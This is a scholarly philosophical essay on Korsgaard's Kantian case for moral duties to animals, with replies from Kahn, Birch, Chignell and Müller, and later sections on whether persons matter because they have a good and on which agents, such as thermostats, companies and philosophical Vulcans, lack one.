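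Street's Humean reply is that a torturer like Caligula, once we imagine him in detail, will seem more like an alien than a human being. Any actual torturer is likely to be confused, or to have other values that his cruelty violates. We also have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, lock him up and try to change him, and these reasons come from our own values, whether or not he shares them. The article adds that Caligula would probably have to hold some implausible belief, for instance that other people have no inner lives.

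This last suggestion fails because Caligula wants people to suffer, so he has to believe that they can. If he thought his victims felt nothing, he would be wrong about the facts, but he would also have no motive for torturing them. The rest of the reply is better, but it concerns whether we have reason to resist Caligula. Critics of the view wanted to say that *he* has a reason to stop, and the Humean cannot say this.

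It is not clear that Korsgaard's argument works against every version of Caligula. It works well against a tyrant who expects his guards to keep order because his pleasure matters, but denies that his victims' pain does. He makes claims on others based on his own good and refuses to recognise theirs. But Caligula might simply overpower people, as Nora simply takes the wine. Or he might love suffering so impartially that he would be glad to suffer himself, in which case he isn't making an exception in his own favour. If Korsgaard tells him that rational action requires him to value all rational beings, he can conclude, as Birch suggests, that he must be incapable of "Rational" action in her sense, and carry on as before. Birch similarly thinks he would be no less rational himself if he judged that eating a cake was bad and ate it anyway.

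If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would show that Caligula is inconsistent, and being able to tell him so truthfully would be a gain. But we would still need guards to restrain him, just as we would if the argument failed.

The article also considers a world inhabited only by coherent Caligulas. Humean constructivism cannot criticise such a society from within, and the author accepts this as a requirement of the position, not a defect. We can call that world horrible only from our own point of view, and its inhabitants could likewise call our world horrible from theirs.

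The Humean gives up more in the case of animals than these examples suggest. It is fairly easy to accept having nothing to say to Caligula, because we don't expect to meet him. But we do meet people who like bacon and don't care what happens to pigs, and the article concedes that their attitude is common and may be perfectly coherent. Many of them may have other values, such as a dislike of cruelty, that would commit them to caring if they thought about it. If someone has no such values, a Humean can offer them new experiences, bargain with them or oppose them politically, but cannot truthfully say that they have made a mistake.

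## Whether we value our good as animals or as rational beings

Someone could accept everything Korsgaard says about people and still see no reason to care about pigs. He could agree that he treats his own good as good from everyone's point of view, and that this commits him to treating other people's good the same way. But when he takes an aspirin for a headache, he could be thinking that pain matters in any animal that feels it, that this pain matters because it is his, or that it matters because it is the pain of a rational being. Any of these thoughts would lead him to take the aspirin, but only the first commits him to caring about pigs.

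Consistency requires us to treat like cases alike, but it does not settle which cases are alike. Kahn therefore thinks Korsgaard's argument for animals can establish only that either we value animal nature wherever it occurs, and so must treat animals as ends in themselves, or we value it in ourselves only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard has to rule out the second option, and she tries to do so with a thought experiment and a more general argument about the things we value.

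### The torture test

Kahn reports a thought experiment from a note to Korsgaard's 2004 lecture. In it, you are about to lose your reason, but you can first decide whether someone will torture you afterwards. If your pain mattered only because you are rational, you should not care which you choose. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who claimed to accept this on reflection would be "lying or engaged in self-deception". She concludes that we value our good as animals, whether or not we can reason.

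Korsgaard's own theory makes the test less decisive than it looks. In rejecting the argument from marginal cases, she held that people who have lost the use of reason are still rational beings, which presumably includes the victim in the test. A Kantian who thinks that only rational beings matter morally can therefore object to the torture because the victim is still a rational being, though a badly damaged one. To avoid this reply, Korsgaard would have to imagine you turning into a healthy rabbit, and it is doubtful that the rabbit would be you.

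She could reply that when we dread the torture, we think about the pain and not about what kind of being will feel it. That is probably true, but what we have in mind at the time may not be our whole reason for caring. A mother who hears her son scream thinks only that he is hurt, but she would not run as fast for every child. Similarly, the fact that you are the victim in the test may explain why you care, even if you don't think about it.

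### Students, corpses and farms

Kahn denies that everyone who gives the answer Korsgaard rules out must be insincere. He relies on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone tells you that he will wipe your brain clean and then torture you. Williams expected people to say that they should be afraid. At most a small handful of Kahn's students say so, and fewer do when he stresses that he is asking whether they *should* be afraid, not whether they *would* be.

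Kahn grants that losing your memories is different from losing your reason. A fish might remember things without being rational. But Kahn finds it hard to imagine a person losing all power to reason and keeping full access to his memories, since he could no longer form them into a meaningful story. So losing your reason seems to Kahn the greater loss. He argues that if students can be sincerely indifferent to torture after the loss of their memories, people can be sincerely indifferent to it after the loss of their reason.

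Since Korsgaard said that *anyone* who gave this answer would be insincere, a few sincere students would be enough to refute her, so it doesn't matter much that Kahn offers impressions from his own classes and not a survey. A more serious problem is that he asks his students about fear. A student who thinks that wiping his brain would end his existence may say he has nothing to fear because the victim will be someone else. He could still think it very important that nobody tortures this other person, and he would presumably prevent it if he had the choice in Korsgaard's test. Kahn also tells his students that the victim in Williams's case keeps the ability to reason, so their answers can't show indifference to the pain of a being without reason. The answers suggest only that people fear for themselves when they think they will be the victim.

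Korsgaard could also restrict her argument to people who do think the torture would matter. Kahn replies that even these people may not value their animal nature as such, and compares their concern to concern for corpses. Many people care what happens to their bodies after they die, and there was an outcry in the 1980s when the public learned that cadavers had been used as crash test dummies. In many parts of the West, the authorities used to execute the worst criminals, have horses tear the bodies apart and display the pieces on pikes, partly because people believed that a dismembered person could not take part in the resurrection. Such concerns don't show that people value all corpses as ends in themselves. They care about a particular corpse because of whose it is, and we may care about our bodies after we lose our reason in the same way.

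The comparison shows that I can care about what happens to me later without caring about everything of the same kind. It does less to explain why we object to the torture. A corpse feels nothing, so our reason for protecting it must be something else, such as the dead person's wishes. The victim of torture is in pain, and that seems to be reason enough to object. A criminal who feared missing the resurrection was also worried about his own future good, not about a corpse for its own sake.

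As further evidence, Kahn notes that most people are little troubled that their religions promise animals no afterlife, or by how farms and laboratories treat animals. One might object that Korsgaard's argument is about how we *should* value our animal nature, not how we do. Kahn answers that consistency alone permits either half of the disjunction, so what it requires of us depends on how we actually value ourselves. That is fair, but the evidence does not favour his view over Korsgaard's. People who valued their own comfort simply as animals would also buy bacon if they never thought about pigs, and this is exactly the inconsistency Korsgaard accuses us of. Most people also condemn a man who kicks a dog out of anger, which suggests that they don't care only about the pain of rational beings.

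### Food, comfort and sex

Korsgaard argues more generally that nothing in the reasoning behind our choices restricts their value to rational beings. She thinks such a restriction would be arbitrary, since much of what we consider good for us is good for us as animals. Her examples are food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain and fear.

Birch suggests that an orthodox Kantian might explain most of this list by saying that food, comfort and freedom from pain and fear help to keep us in a condition to reason, so they are good for us as rational beings too. Sex is harder to explain this way, though the Kantian could say, at a stretch, that reproduction keeps a community of rational beings going. If people have sex only for enjoyment, it is a contingent fact about their psychology that they see any good in it, and many rational people, including Kant, have seen none. Birch grants that we can,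 and often do, value ourselves as sentient beings. But Korsgaard has to show that we *must*. For this she needs at least one clear example of an end that we have to value even though it does nothing for us as rational beings, and Birch doubts that she can find one.

The Kantian's explanation does not fit all our choices. A patient who asks for a general anaesthetic gives up her reason for an hour in order to avoid pain. If pain were bad only because it interferes with thinking, it would be odd to avoid it by giving up thinking altogether. She might fear that the shock would affect her mind later, but most patients would want the anaesthetic even if the surgeon promised that the pain would have no lasting effect. Birch can accept all this, because it shows only what we do value. A Vulcan, one of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, might refuse the anaesthetic without being any less rational.

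How much the Vulcan matters depends on whom Korsgaard is trying to convince. Her argument starts from an end that somebody has chosen. Nobody has to choose relief from pain for its own sake, but on her view anyone who does must think it is good. She can therefore ask the patient why relief is good, even if she has nothing to ask the Vulcan. But Birch is right that this would not show that every rational agent must value animals. He also doubts that the patient has to think her end is good.

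Even the patient can avoid this conclusion, however, by agreeing that relief is good for her as an animal but adding that it counts only because she is a rational animal. Kahn thinks this position is supported by Korsgaard's original regress argument, in which the power of rational choice is the final condition of the goodness of anything else. He argues that if animal interests become good only because a rational being chooses to value them, they can't have the same status as the rational nature that gives them their value. The restriction to rational beings would then follow from Korsgaard's own reasoning, so it would not be arbitrary.

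In her later work, Korsgaard answers that the value of rational nature also comes from valuing, so rational beings do not start out with a worth that animals could only borrow from them. A being can also receive value without being able to confer it, just as a newborn can inherit a house. But on this view, she can no longer treat the power of rational choice as the sole source of value for all other goods. She therefore has to revise the original regress argument, rather than just extend it, if it is to cover animals.

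### Because it is mine, or because I can confer value

Chignell, the reviewer who objected to the bootstrapping in Korsgaard's argument, suggests two other reasons why a person might treat his good as absolutely good. One is that it is *his*. Korsgaard writes that the gardener's only reason for taking her end to be absolutely good is that it is good for *her*. If the gardener's reason includes the fact that the good is hers, we can't simply apply it to a pig's good. At most it would follow that the pig ought to treat its own good as absolutely good because it is the pig's, and pigs can't do that.

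Korsgaard has a good answer to this. The word "me" may only indicate whose good is in question, as when someone says he is moving his chair because the sun is shining on him. In the next sentence of the passage, she says the gardener acts "simply because I am a creature with a final good", a description that fits others too. More importantly, the gardener is supposed to be claiming that her good matters from everyone's point of view. "Because it is mine" gives her neighbour no reason to agree, since he could say the same about his own good. She can drop the claim and pursue her good as Nora pursued the wine, without thinking it concerns anyone else, but to keep the claim she needs a reason that doesn't depend on which creature she is.

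Korsgaard's reason might still apply only to people. Chignell also suggests that our good counts because we are *able* to treat it as absolutely good. On Korsgaard's view, a good is absolutely good only if somebody treats it that way, and a dog can't. Chignell thinks a constructivist could reasonably base moral standing on this ability, and points out that this would lead back to Kant's position.

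Korsgaard rejects this, arguing that the gardener has not yet made a choice that she could respect. But the gardener already has the ability to choose, and Chignell needs only that. A better reply is that this ability doesn't explain why she should choose her comfort over her discomfort. She has to care about the difference, which a dog also feels. This shows that having a good is part of her reason, though not that it is the whole of it, because she might value only the good of beings who can confer value.

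The torture test doesn't seem to exclude this combination, because you can confer value now on what will happen to you when the torture begins and you can no longer confer it. A person can arrange for someone to look after her when she no longer understands what is happening, and she might say that her future comfort matters because she, a rational being, cares about it in advance. She could extend the same concern to pigs, but nothing would oblige her to. Korsgaard can call this arbitrary, but as a constructivist she cannot say that the pig's pain mattered all along and that this woman has failed to notice. Korsgaard has a good answer to someone who says that his good matters because it is his, but I don't think she has one that would force this woman to change her mind.

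### The animal in us

Tamar Schapiro's *Animal nature within and without* (2022) is about the relation between our own animal nature and the animals around us. It was one of three comments in a symposium on *Fellow Creatures*, along with one by MacLean and R. Jay Wallace's *Mattering, value, and our obligations to the animals* (2022). Korsgaard answered all three in *Valuing animals, nature, and our own animal nature* (2022).

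A scholar absorbed in her work might treat her body as equipment. She takes hunger as a sign that it needs food, and she eats so that she can go on thinking. Birch's orthodox Kantian explains the value of food in this way. Another person might look after her body as a rider looks after a horse, and feel that it deserves some comfort for its own sake. She already values the good of a creature that cannot reason. If she thinks that other such creatures don't matter, she has to explain why this one does, and her only reason may be that it is hers.

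Korsgaard sometimes writes as if the rational self were separate from the animal self, as when she says that the rational self confers value on the animal self. This separation would help her argument, but it does not fit our experience of pain very well. A man with a headache is himself in pain, and he also decides to take the aspirin. He does not experience the pain as belonging to an animal he is responsible for. Korsgaard's considered view seems closer to treating the two as one self, because she attributes moral standing to the subject of a whole life, the same subject in infancy, adulthood and dementia.

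If the same person both reasons and feels pain, it may not always be possible to say whether he values himself as a rational being or as an animal. He has never had to ask, because he has always been both. The question arises when he considers a pig, which can feel pain but cannot reason. He may then have to decide what he values about himself, and his earlier choices need not settle this. That is awkward for Korsgaard, who says that we have already committed ourselves to the other animals, but it is just as awkward for someone who says that we have only ever valued ourselves as rational beings.

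### If some animals are rational too

Even if we value ourselves only as rational beings, this need not exclude every other animal. Colin McLear, another philosopher who reviewed the book in 2020, thinks Korsgaard may have drawn the line between rational and non-rational beings in the wrong place. She holds that rational beings can control their beliefs and desires because they can think about them as their own. McLear separates these abilities and cites experiments suggesting that some animals have the control without the self-conscious thought.

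In some experiments, an animal has to tell two patterns apart and is penalized for a wrong answer. It can also choose a third option, which skips to a new trial without a penalty. As the patterns become harder to distinguish, dolphins, chimpanzees, monkeys and rats use this option in much the same way as people who report that they feel unsure. McLear infers that the animals detect a conflict between two ways of seeing the pattern and hold back their first response. If this kind of control makes a being rational, Kantians could protect many animals without changing their view of the value of reason.

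The experiments don't show that a rat can ask whether its hunger is a good reason to eat, which is the ability Korsgaard means by reason. A rat that skips a hard trial may be avoiding a likely penalty without evaluating anything. Counting animals as rational in Kant's full sense also has a drawback. Müller (2022) points out in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals* that beings that are autonomous in this sense have moral duties as well as claims. Rats could then be blamed for stealing food, which few people who want to protect them would want.

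### What we would owe the animals

Müller mainly asks what Korsgaard's argument would show if it succeeded. According to him, she keeps Kant's view that people owe duties to each other only under a law they make together. Her laws protect animals, but their authority comes entirely from us, so he thinks she has only given Kant's duties regarding animals a new name. He concedes that she extends them to far more animals than Kant did. She says that animals "obligate" us by reminding us of what we have in common with them, but on Kant's view a hissing cat does something similar. Its fear calls for our sympathy, so the cat unwittingly helps to determine what we should do.

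McLear has a related worry that Korsgaard's account seems to make the wrong of factory farming depend on facts about us, when it ought to depend on facts about the animals. On her account, factory farming is wrong because it conflicts with something we endorse when we pursue our own good.

Müller also argues that such duties would be fairly weak. If we have to respect animals only to be consistent with how we value ourselves, then ignoring them is inconsistent, and we don't usually think consistency is very important. A woman who has started a vegetable garden might owe it to herself to tend it until the harvest, but if someone needs her help, she should obviously leave the garden. Müller concludes that Korsgaard has not shown that our duties to animals are as important as our duties to people.

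This confuses the reason for a duty with how we come to recognise it. Suppose a father feeds one of his hungry twins and forgets the other. His wife may persuade him by pointing out his inconsistency, but his reason to feed the other twin is that she is hungry too. If he refused, nobody would say that his main fault was inconsistency. Korsgaard can likewise say that the pig's pain is the reason not to hurt it, and that consistency only shows us that we already accept reasons of this kind. This also answers part of McLear's worry, although on Korsgaard's theory the pig's pain would still give nobody a reason if there were no rational beings to treat it as one.

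Müller is right that the two kinds of duty differ. A lender can demand her money or let the borrower off, and a pig can do neither. But it isn't clear that this makes the duty to the pig any lighter. A baby can neither demand care nor excuse its parents from providing it, and we don't think this makes the parents' duty trivial.

Korsgaard thinks we may neuter our pets, even if they are naturally inclined to raise young, because we can give them good substitutes for what they lose. Many farmers would say that their animals also have good lives, apart from being short. Birch also asks why slaughter could not be consistent with an animal's good if neutering is. Korsgaard can reply that life itself is the animal's good, so nothing could make up for losing it. But she must then treat survival as more central to an animal's good than reproduction, although on Aristotle's account both belong to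 its function.

### If the extension to animals fails

If Kahn or Chignell is right, and we value our good only as the good of rational beings, Kantians still have other ways to protect animals. Some, including Lara Denis, argue that Kant's duty to cultivate sympathy already requires us to be vegetarians. Müller would rather give up the idea that we owe duties only to fellow lawmakers. He notes that Kant derives our particular duties mainly from two ends that everyone ought to have, their own perfection and others' happiness, and that neither depends much on making laws together.

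Korsgaard's argument about human beings could also still hold. The gardener would still start from what is good for her, and consistency would still require her to take other people's good seriously, since they too can reason and have a good. She would owe nothing to rabbits on these grounds, but part of what she valued about herself would still be that things can go well or badly for her. The same objections about people would apply to this version as before. Godfrey-Smith, for example, rejects the basic Kantian steps, not just their application to animals.

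If Birch's orthodox Kantian is right, much less of the argument holds. A rational being would have to value only what keeps it able to reason. It would not have to care about enjoying the vegetables, or about its own pain except when pain disturbs its thinking. It would have a reason to preserve its ability to reason, but no grounds for choosing among ends that don't affect that ability, so Korsgaard's complaint about Kant would apply here too.

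## Whether a person's good matters because the person does

When a stranger is in pain, most of us think that her pain matters and that she matters, but it is less clear which explains the other. Her pain might matter because she does, or she might matter because things like pain can be bad for her. We can ignore the question in everyday life, since the people we meet all have a good of their own. But the answer could determine how we should treat a rational being for which nothing can go well or badly. If persons matter because they have a good, such a being would not matter for its own sake. If a person's good matters because the person does, her worth may come from something other than having a good, and that being might share it.

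### Wanting something for someone's sake

Stephen Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, defines a person's good, or welfare, as what we should want for her insofar as we care about her. We might instead expect to explain caring about someone as wanting what is good for her. Darwall answers that we can want someone's good without caring about her. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money for its own sake because they associate it with other things they want. Similarly, a hospital manager whose superiors have praised him for years for his recovery rates might come to want patients to recover, for no further reason. If a patient died, he would be disappointed but not sad for her. Someone who cares about the patient wants her to recover *for her sake*. Darwall denies that his definition is circular, because he thinks care is a psychological state we can identify without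 defining it.

Darwall supports the definition with the example of a novelist who happily believes his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold twelve. Two of the novelist's friends might agree on all the facts, including how pleasant the belief is, and still disagree about whether it is good for him. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about whether to want it for his sake.

They might instead be disagreeing about what the novelist himself has reason to want. To rule this out, Darwall describes a depressed man who stays at home although he knows he would be better off going out with friends. "Why think I am worth caring for?" the man asks. He is mistaken about his worth, but he isn't contradicting himself, so "good for him" cannot simply mean "what he has reason to want". Darwall thinks the man is right, though, that if he were not worth caring for, the fact that an evening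 out would be good for him would not be a reason for anyone to want it.

### A value in the person

David Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, uses an earlier statement of Darwall's definition to argue that persons have a worth that does not depend on their good. He was having chemotherapy when he heard another philosopher defend his own right to choose between smoking and a longer life. Velleman later worked out why this had insulted him.

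Velleman argues that what we want for a person's sake is worth wanting only if the person is worth caring about, just as a means is worth having only if the end is. A person's good therefore has only conditional value. The person's own value cannot consist in being good for someone, because then it would matter only if that someone mattered, and the same question would arise again. Velleman concludes that each person has a value in himself that is not a value *for* anybody. He identifies this value with what Kant called dignity, which persons have because of their rational nature. The smoker talked as if only benefits and harms were at stake, but his pleasures would not matter if he himself had no worth.

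Velleman infers that we cannot weigh benefits against the worth of the person who receives them, and that it is wrong to end one's life merely because one isn't getting enough out of it. This is less convincing, because a daughter who agrees to stop her dying mother's treatment to spare her miserable final weeks acts for her mother's sake. She minds the misery because her mother matters to her. Velleman accepts that euthanasia may be right for a patient in unbearable pain, but his reason is that such pain leaves the patient unable to choose any end except relief, and so has already undermined her dignity.

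Even if the regress argument works, it shows only that people are worth caring about, not why. Parents care about a newborn for its own sake although it cannot yet reason, and many people care about their dogs in the same way. Perhaps babies and dogs are worth caring about just because things can go well or badly for them. Velleman admits in a note that he makes a leap in equating the value we appreciate when we care about a person with the value we respect. He returns to the problem in *Beyond Price* (2015), where he describes respect as a form of self-restraint that keeps us from violating someone's autonomy, and says it therefore doesn't explain why we care about her good. He proposes that rational nature warrants love as well as respect. This may explain how we feel about our friends, but it is harder to apply to a dog.

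Darwall distinguishes care, which responds to a person's welfare, from respect, which responds to the person's capacity to act freely. When a toddler refuses his broccoli, his parents need to consider the refusal only as a sign of how unpleasant the meal will be for him. Once he has grown up, his refusal counts in its own right, and parents who still consider only what is good for him are treating him as a child. This leaves room for the view that we are worth caring about because we have a good, and worthy of respect because we can choose.

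### Being good for oneself

In *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, Nandi Theunissen (2023) starts from the person's good. She holds that things, including human beings, are valuable only because they do or could benefit someone.

Theunissen therefore has to answer the regress argument. She agrees with Velleman about means. Spreading lies about an election may help white nationalists, but this gives nobody a reason to do it, because their cause is bad. Music, however, can enrich a person without being a means to anything else. She thinks this explains why listening is worthwhile, without our needing to add that the listener is valuable. In earlier work she had accepted that our own value follows from the value of what is good for us. She changed her mind after the philosopher Kenneth Walden suggested that this conceded a lot to her opponents.

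Darwall's depressed man could grant that the music would enrich him and still ask why that matters. Theunissen can reply that enriching someone is the kind of thing that gives us reasons, and that the man fails to see this. Darwall thinks the man is wrong about himself, while on Theunissen's view he is wrong about what the music would do for him. Darwall's description fits the man better, since he complains about his own worth and not about the music, though his account of what is wrong may be mistaken.

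If our value doesn't follow from the value of what is good for us, Theunissen needs another explanation of it. People are often good for each other, but she does not want a person's worth to depend on her role in other people's lives. She proposes that people are valuable because they can be good *for themselves*, by which she means good for their own lives. Human beings live well by valuing things. They adopt ends that give their lives a structure, as an interest in philosophy might get someone out of bed on a Sunday morning for a conference. The capacity to value is itself valuable because using it well makes up a good life, and a good life is good for the person living it. (The reviewer of her earlier book in *The Value of Humanity by Nandi Theunissen* (2021) finds it a strain to say that a capacity benefits its own exercise, but lets this pass.)

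Theunissen concludes that we have reason to protect other people's capacity to value and to support them in using it. We should help them judge which ends are better for them, without ranking the ends ourselves. But it isn't obvious why one person's being good for herself should give anyone else a reason to act. Theunissen borrows an answer from Thomas Nagel, who held that everyone has reason to want anyone's pain to stop. Nagel didn't extend this claim to someone's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro, but Theunissen does, because the climb takes skill, training and trust, which anyone can recognise as part of a good human life.

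Godfrey-Smith's objection to Korsgaard applies here too. A man may understand why the climb is good for his neighbour and still see no reason to help her train for it. Theunissen says she relies on Nagel's principle without defending it.

#### Whether people who can live better would matter more

If people matter because they can live good lives, those who can live better might seem to matter more. Theunissen's answer is that our worth depends on the capacity to value and not on how well life turns out. A prisoner whose circumstances prevent him from living well is worth no less for that. Someone who values cruel things hasn't lost the capacity to value better ones. (Theunissen also doubts that enjoying another person's oppression is good for anyone. She argues that people need some virtue in order to live well, as a man who contacts his relatives only when he wants something misses the pleasure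 of being close to them.)

This handles bad luck and bad character, but it helps less when the capacity itself is weak, as in advanced dementia. If the capacity is valuable because it makes a good life possible, then a greater capacity would seem to be more valuable, as a sharper knife is a better knife. Theunissen could say that everyone above some minimum counts equally, but it is unclear why differences above that minimum would not matter.

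Velleman has a similar problem. He says that dignity does not come in degrees that we ought to maximise. But the ability to reason does come in degrees, and he thinks pain can destroy a person's dignity by taking this ability away. Basing a person's worth simply on her having a good is safer in this respect, because someone with advanced dementia can still be comfortable or in pain.

### Does either come first for Korsgaard?

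In *On the Value of People and Animals*, Korsgaard seems at first to agree with Velleman. She complains that utilitarians treat people and animals as "receptacles" for pleasure or satisfaction. On their view, there is no net loss of value if a farmer painlessly kills a pig and replaces it with an equally happy one. She replies that "what happens to people matters because people matter", not the other way round. Yet she also says that animals matter simply because good and bad things can happen to them, which sounds closer to Theunissen's view.

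The claim that an individual's good matters because the individual does is compatible with the claim that the individual matters only because it has a good. A mutual insurance society pays for a member's broken leg because she is a member, but it accepts people as members because they can break their legs. Likewise, a pig's pain might matter because the pig does, even if the pig matters only because it can be in pain or otherwise do well or badly.

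In Korsgaard's theory, however, valuing a creature just is treating its good as worth pursuing, and therefore nothing corresponds to joining the society before making a claim. If so, neither the valuing nor the treating comes first.

The case of the hospital manager shows that this needs a small correction. He thinks his patients' recovery is worth pursuing for its own sake, but he does not value the patients. To value them, he would have to want their recovery for *their* sake. Korsgaard agrees, since she says that on the Kantian view what happens to you matters for your own sake. But as a constructivist, she cannot explain this by saying that you had worth before anyone valued you.

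She can still explain why the second pig does not make up for the first, and her explanation is much the same as her reason for refusing to add up different people's happiness. A greater pleasure next week can compensate me for giving up a small one today, but your pleasure cannot. Unlike Velleman, she can explain why each creature is irreplaceable without positing a separate worth inside it.

So she mostly rejects the question of which comes first, and for animals this seems right. Once a rabbit's good counts for the rabbit's sake, it is hard to see what else valuing the rabbit could involve. But persons also make choices, which can deserve respect even when nothing good or bad for them is at stake.

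### Respecting a being without a good

Suppose the angel to whom the borrower made his lying promise is compiling a catalogue of the stars. It chose this project for reasons and works at it steadily. But the angel would be no better off if it finished the catalogue, and no worse off if someone burned it.

On Theunissen's account, the angel would have no worth of the kind that persons have, because it cannot be good for itself. Astronomers might find it useful, but she does not want anyone's worth to rest on being useful to others. But she might well reject the example. In her view, living well consists in using one's powers well in pursuit of worthwhile ends, at least for human beings, so she could say that an angel that uses its powers this way is already doing well.

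For Velleman, dignity is not a value for anybody, so the angel could have it without being able to benefit from anything. But he argues for dignity by starting from the fact that a person's good matters and working out what must be true for it to matter. The angel has no good whose importance needs explaining. Velleman can say the angel has dignity because it shares our rational nature, but then he relies on the leap from what makes people worth caring about to what makes them worthy of respect.

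Darwall defines a being's welfare as what we should want for it out of care. On this definition, any being we can sensibly care about can have a welfare, and Darwall accepts this even for species and natural places, which feel nothing. So if it makes sense to care about the angel, some things are good for it. If a being had no good, nobody could sensibly care about it. People could still respect it, though, because respecting someone means attending to what she values rather than to what is good for her. Korsgaard can say something similar, since the standing of a lawmaker does not depend on using it for one's own needs.

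Respecting the angel would at least mean not lying to it. The borrower's trick gives the angel no more chance to agree than a human lender, although the angel loses nothing by it. People can also wrong each other without doing any harm. If a clerk throws away a woman's ballot in an election that isn't close, and she never finds out, her life goes no worse, but he has still wronged her, apparently because the vote was hers to cast. If that is the reason, it applies to the angel too. One could object that we protect votes only because people generally live better when they have them, so the angel's ballot would not matter for the angel's sake. But the woman's complaint would be about what the clerk did to *her*, and she could make it even if she knew that nobody's life had gone any worse.

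Keeping promises to the angel would make sense for the same reason. If an astronomer promised to return the angel's telescope on Tuesday and brought it back on Friday, she could apologise, but she could not make up for the delay by benefiting the angel in some other way.

It is harder to say whether an astronomer should help the angel with its catalogue. The angel has an end that she could make her own, as Kant asks. The nearest human case may be an executor who scatters a man's ashes where he asked. She does this because he wanted it, without supposing that he will enjoy it. But things once went well or badly for him, and the executor may be acting out of affection for the man he was. The astronomer would have only the angel's choice to act on. Darwall says that a person's values give others a reason to *permit* her to pursue them, which is much less than a reason to help her. An astronomer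 who had no use for the catalogue could probably let the angel work on it alone without showing disrespect.

If a firefighter could save only the angel or a human being from a fire, he should surely save the human being, who is the only one with anything to lose. Velleman could agree, because he thinks dignity requires us to treat persons properly, but not always to keep them in existence. He would still think it wrong to destroy the angel for money. It is hard to see what would be wrong with this on Theunissen's account if nobody else needed the angel.

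## Which agents lack a good of their own

By stipulation, the angel with the star catalogue has a project but nothing to gain or lose. Some theories of welfare rule this combination out. If achieving our aims is good for us in itself, the angel would be better off for finishing its catalogue, even if it didn't enjoy the result. On stricter theories, many things that plan and act have nothing to gain or lose.

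### Goals, harm and feeling

An agent has a goal when it acts to bring something about and adjusts what it does as circumstances change. It can be harmed when something can be bad for it, not just for others who use it or care about it. It feels when some of its experiences are pleasant or unpleasant, as relief and pain are.

In animals, pursuing goals, having feelings, and being benefited or harmed usually occur together, but one can occur without another. A chess program has the goal of winning and presumably feels nothing when it loses. An animal fixed to a rock might enjoy warm water without doing anything to get it. A man whose friends mock him behind his back may never feel worse for it, but most people would say they have harmed him.

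Harm also differs from damage. DeGrazia (2022) points out in *Robots with Moral Status?* that the moon needs to avoid obliteration to go on existing, but has no interest in whether it does.

A being can also be conscious, in that it has some subjective experience, without feeling anything good or bad. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers discusses the philosopher Declan Smithies's example of a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and never experiences anything else. Smithies thinks nothing could make the blob's life go better or worse, but Chalmers is less sure.

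### What the theories require

On Korsgaard's theory, a creature has a final good if it maintains itself and experiences its own condition as good or bad. Philosophers of welfare mostly discuss three other theories, each with looser and stricter versions.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for an agent in themselves. Many philosophers reject the natural view that pleasure is a feeling, because a hot bath, a crossword and an award don't seem to have any one feeling in common. They say instead that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it or is pleased to have it. Timothy Schroeder holds that pleasure is a representation that one's desires are, on balance, better satisfied than before. A machine might have pleasure of this kind without being conscious.

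On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) illustrates two senses of "want" with a remark by George H. W. Bush, who explained why he had given in to some of his opponents' demands over the deficit by saying, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". In one sense he did want to, since he chose to do it. Mogensen calls this behavioural desire, which is just a disposition to bring something about. Bush lacked attitudinal desire, which involves finding the prospect appealing.

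Mogensen agrees with the philosophers Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood that only attitudinal desires, which involve finding something appealing, count towards welfare. Suppose a guest leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness. He did what he was most disposed to do, so if behavioural desires (dispositions to act) counted, he would have given up nothing. Mogensen adds that finding something appealing involves affect (emotions and similar states), or at least a disposition to have it.

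Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Perfectionists, who belong to this group, think a being does well by developing the capacities that make it the kind of thing it is.

### Thermostats and companies

Korsgaard allows that cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner, and being free of dust is good for a thermostat in the same way. But a thermostat regulates the temperature of the room, does nothing to maintain itself, and presumably feels nothing. It comes closest to having a good on a very loose desire theory, on which a thing wants whatever it tends to bring about. Daniel Dennett thinks we can attribute desires to anything whose behaviour they help us predict, but only if doing so explains the behaviour better than treating the thing as a mere device does. This condition excludes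 thermostats, because their wiring explains everything they do.

It is harder to say whether companies lack a good of their own. A company replaces its staff and equipment much as a plant replaces its cells, and it works to stay in business. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, grants for the sake of argument that companies are not conscious, but argues that they have well-being on most theories. They have goals that guide their decisions, and if a desire is whatever plays this role, they have desires. They can also achieve things. A company's good is not just the sum of its members' good. If a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, its employees and shareholders gain, but the company loses assets and may be worse off.

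The last example doesn't rule out that a company has only a functional good, because a company could have only that and still have interests distinct from its members' interests. A car has only a functional good, yet if a man lends his car to all his friends, it will be bad for the car even though everyone may be better off.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems have well-being, but they want to exclude companies. They compare Microsoft to a marionette, whose movements we explain by what the puppeteer thinks about them. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of his beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. They conclude that Microsoft doesn't really have beliefs or desires of its own. But a company's procedures can commit it to a plan that none of its members wanted, and the plan still seems to be the company's even if people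 have to carry it out. Mogensen's explanation is simpler. A company may have behavioural desires, but it has no emotions, and he remarks that "we do not feel sympathy for Samsung."

### Philosophical Vulcans

Chalmers imagines conscious beings that perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, to distinguish them from the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who do have some feelings. No known human is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain, also has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good experiences.

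Philosophical Vulcans feel no joy or sorrow, but they can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping their families, because they judge these things to be important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and about as bad as killing a human being. He supports this by considering people whose joys and sorrows are very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange for the small step from faint feelings to none to make an enormous difference. If they matter much less, we should care less about actual people with a narrow emotional range, which he also finds monstrous.

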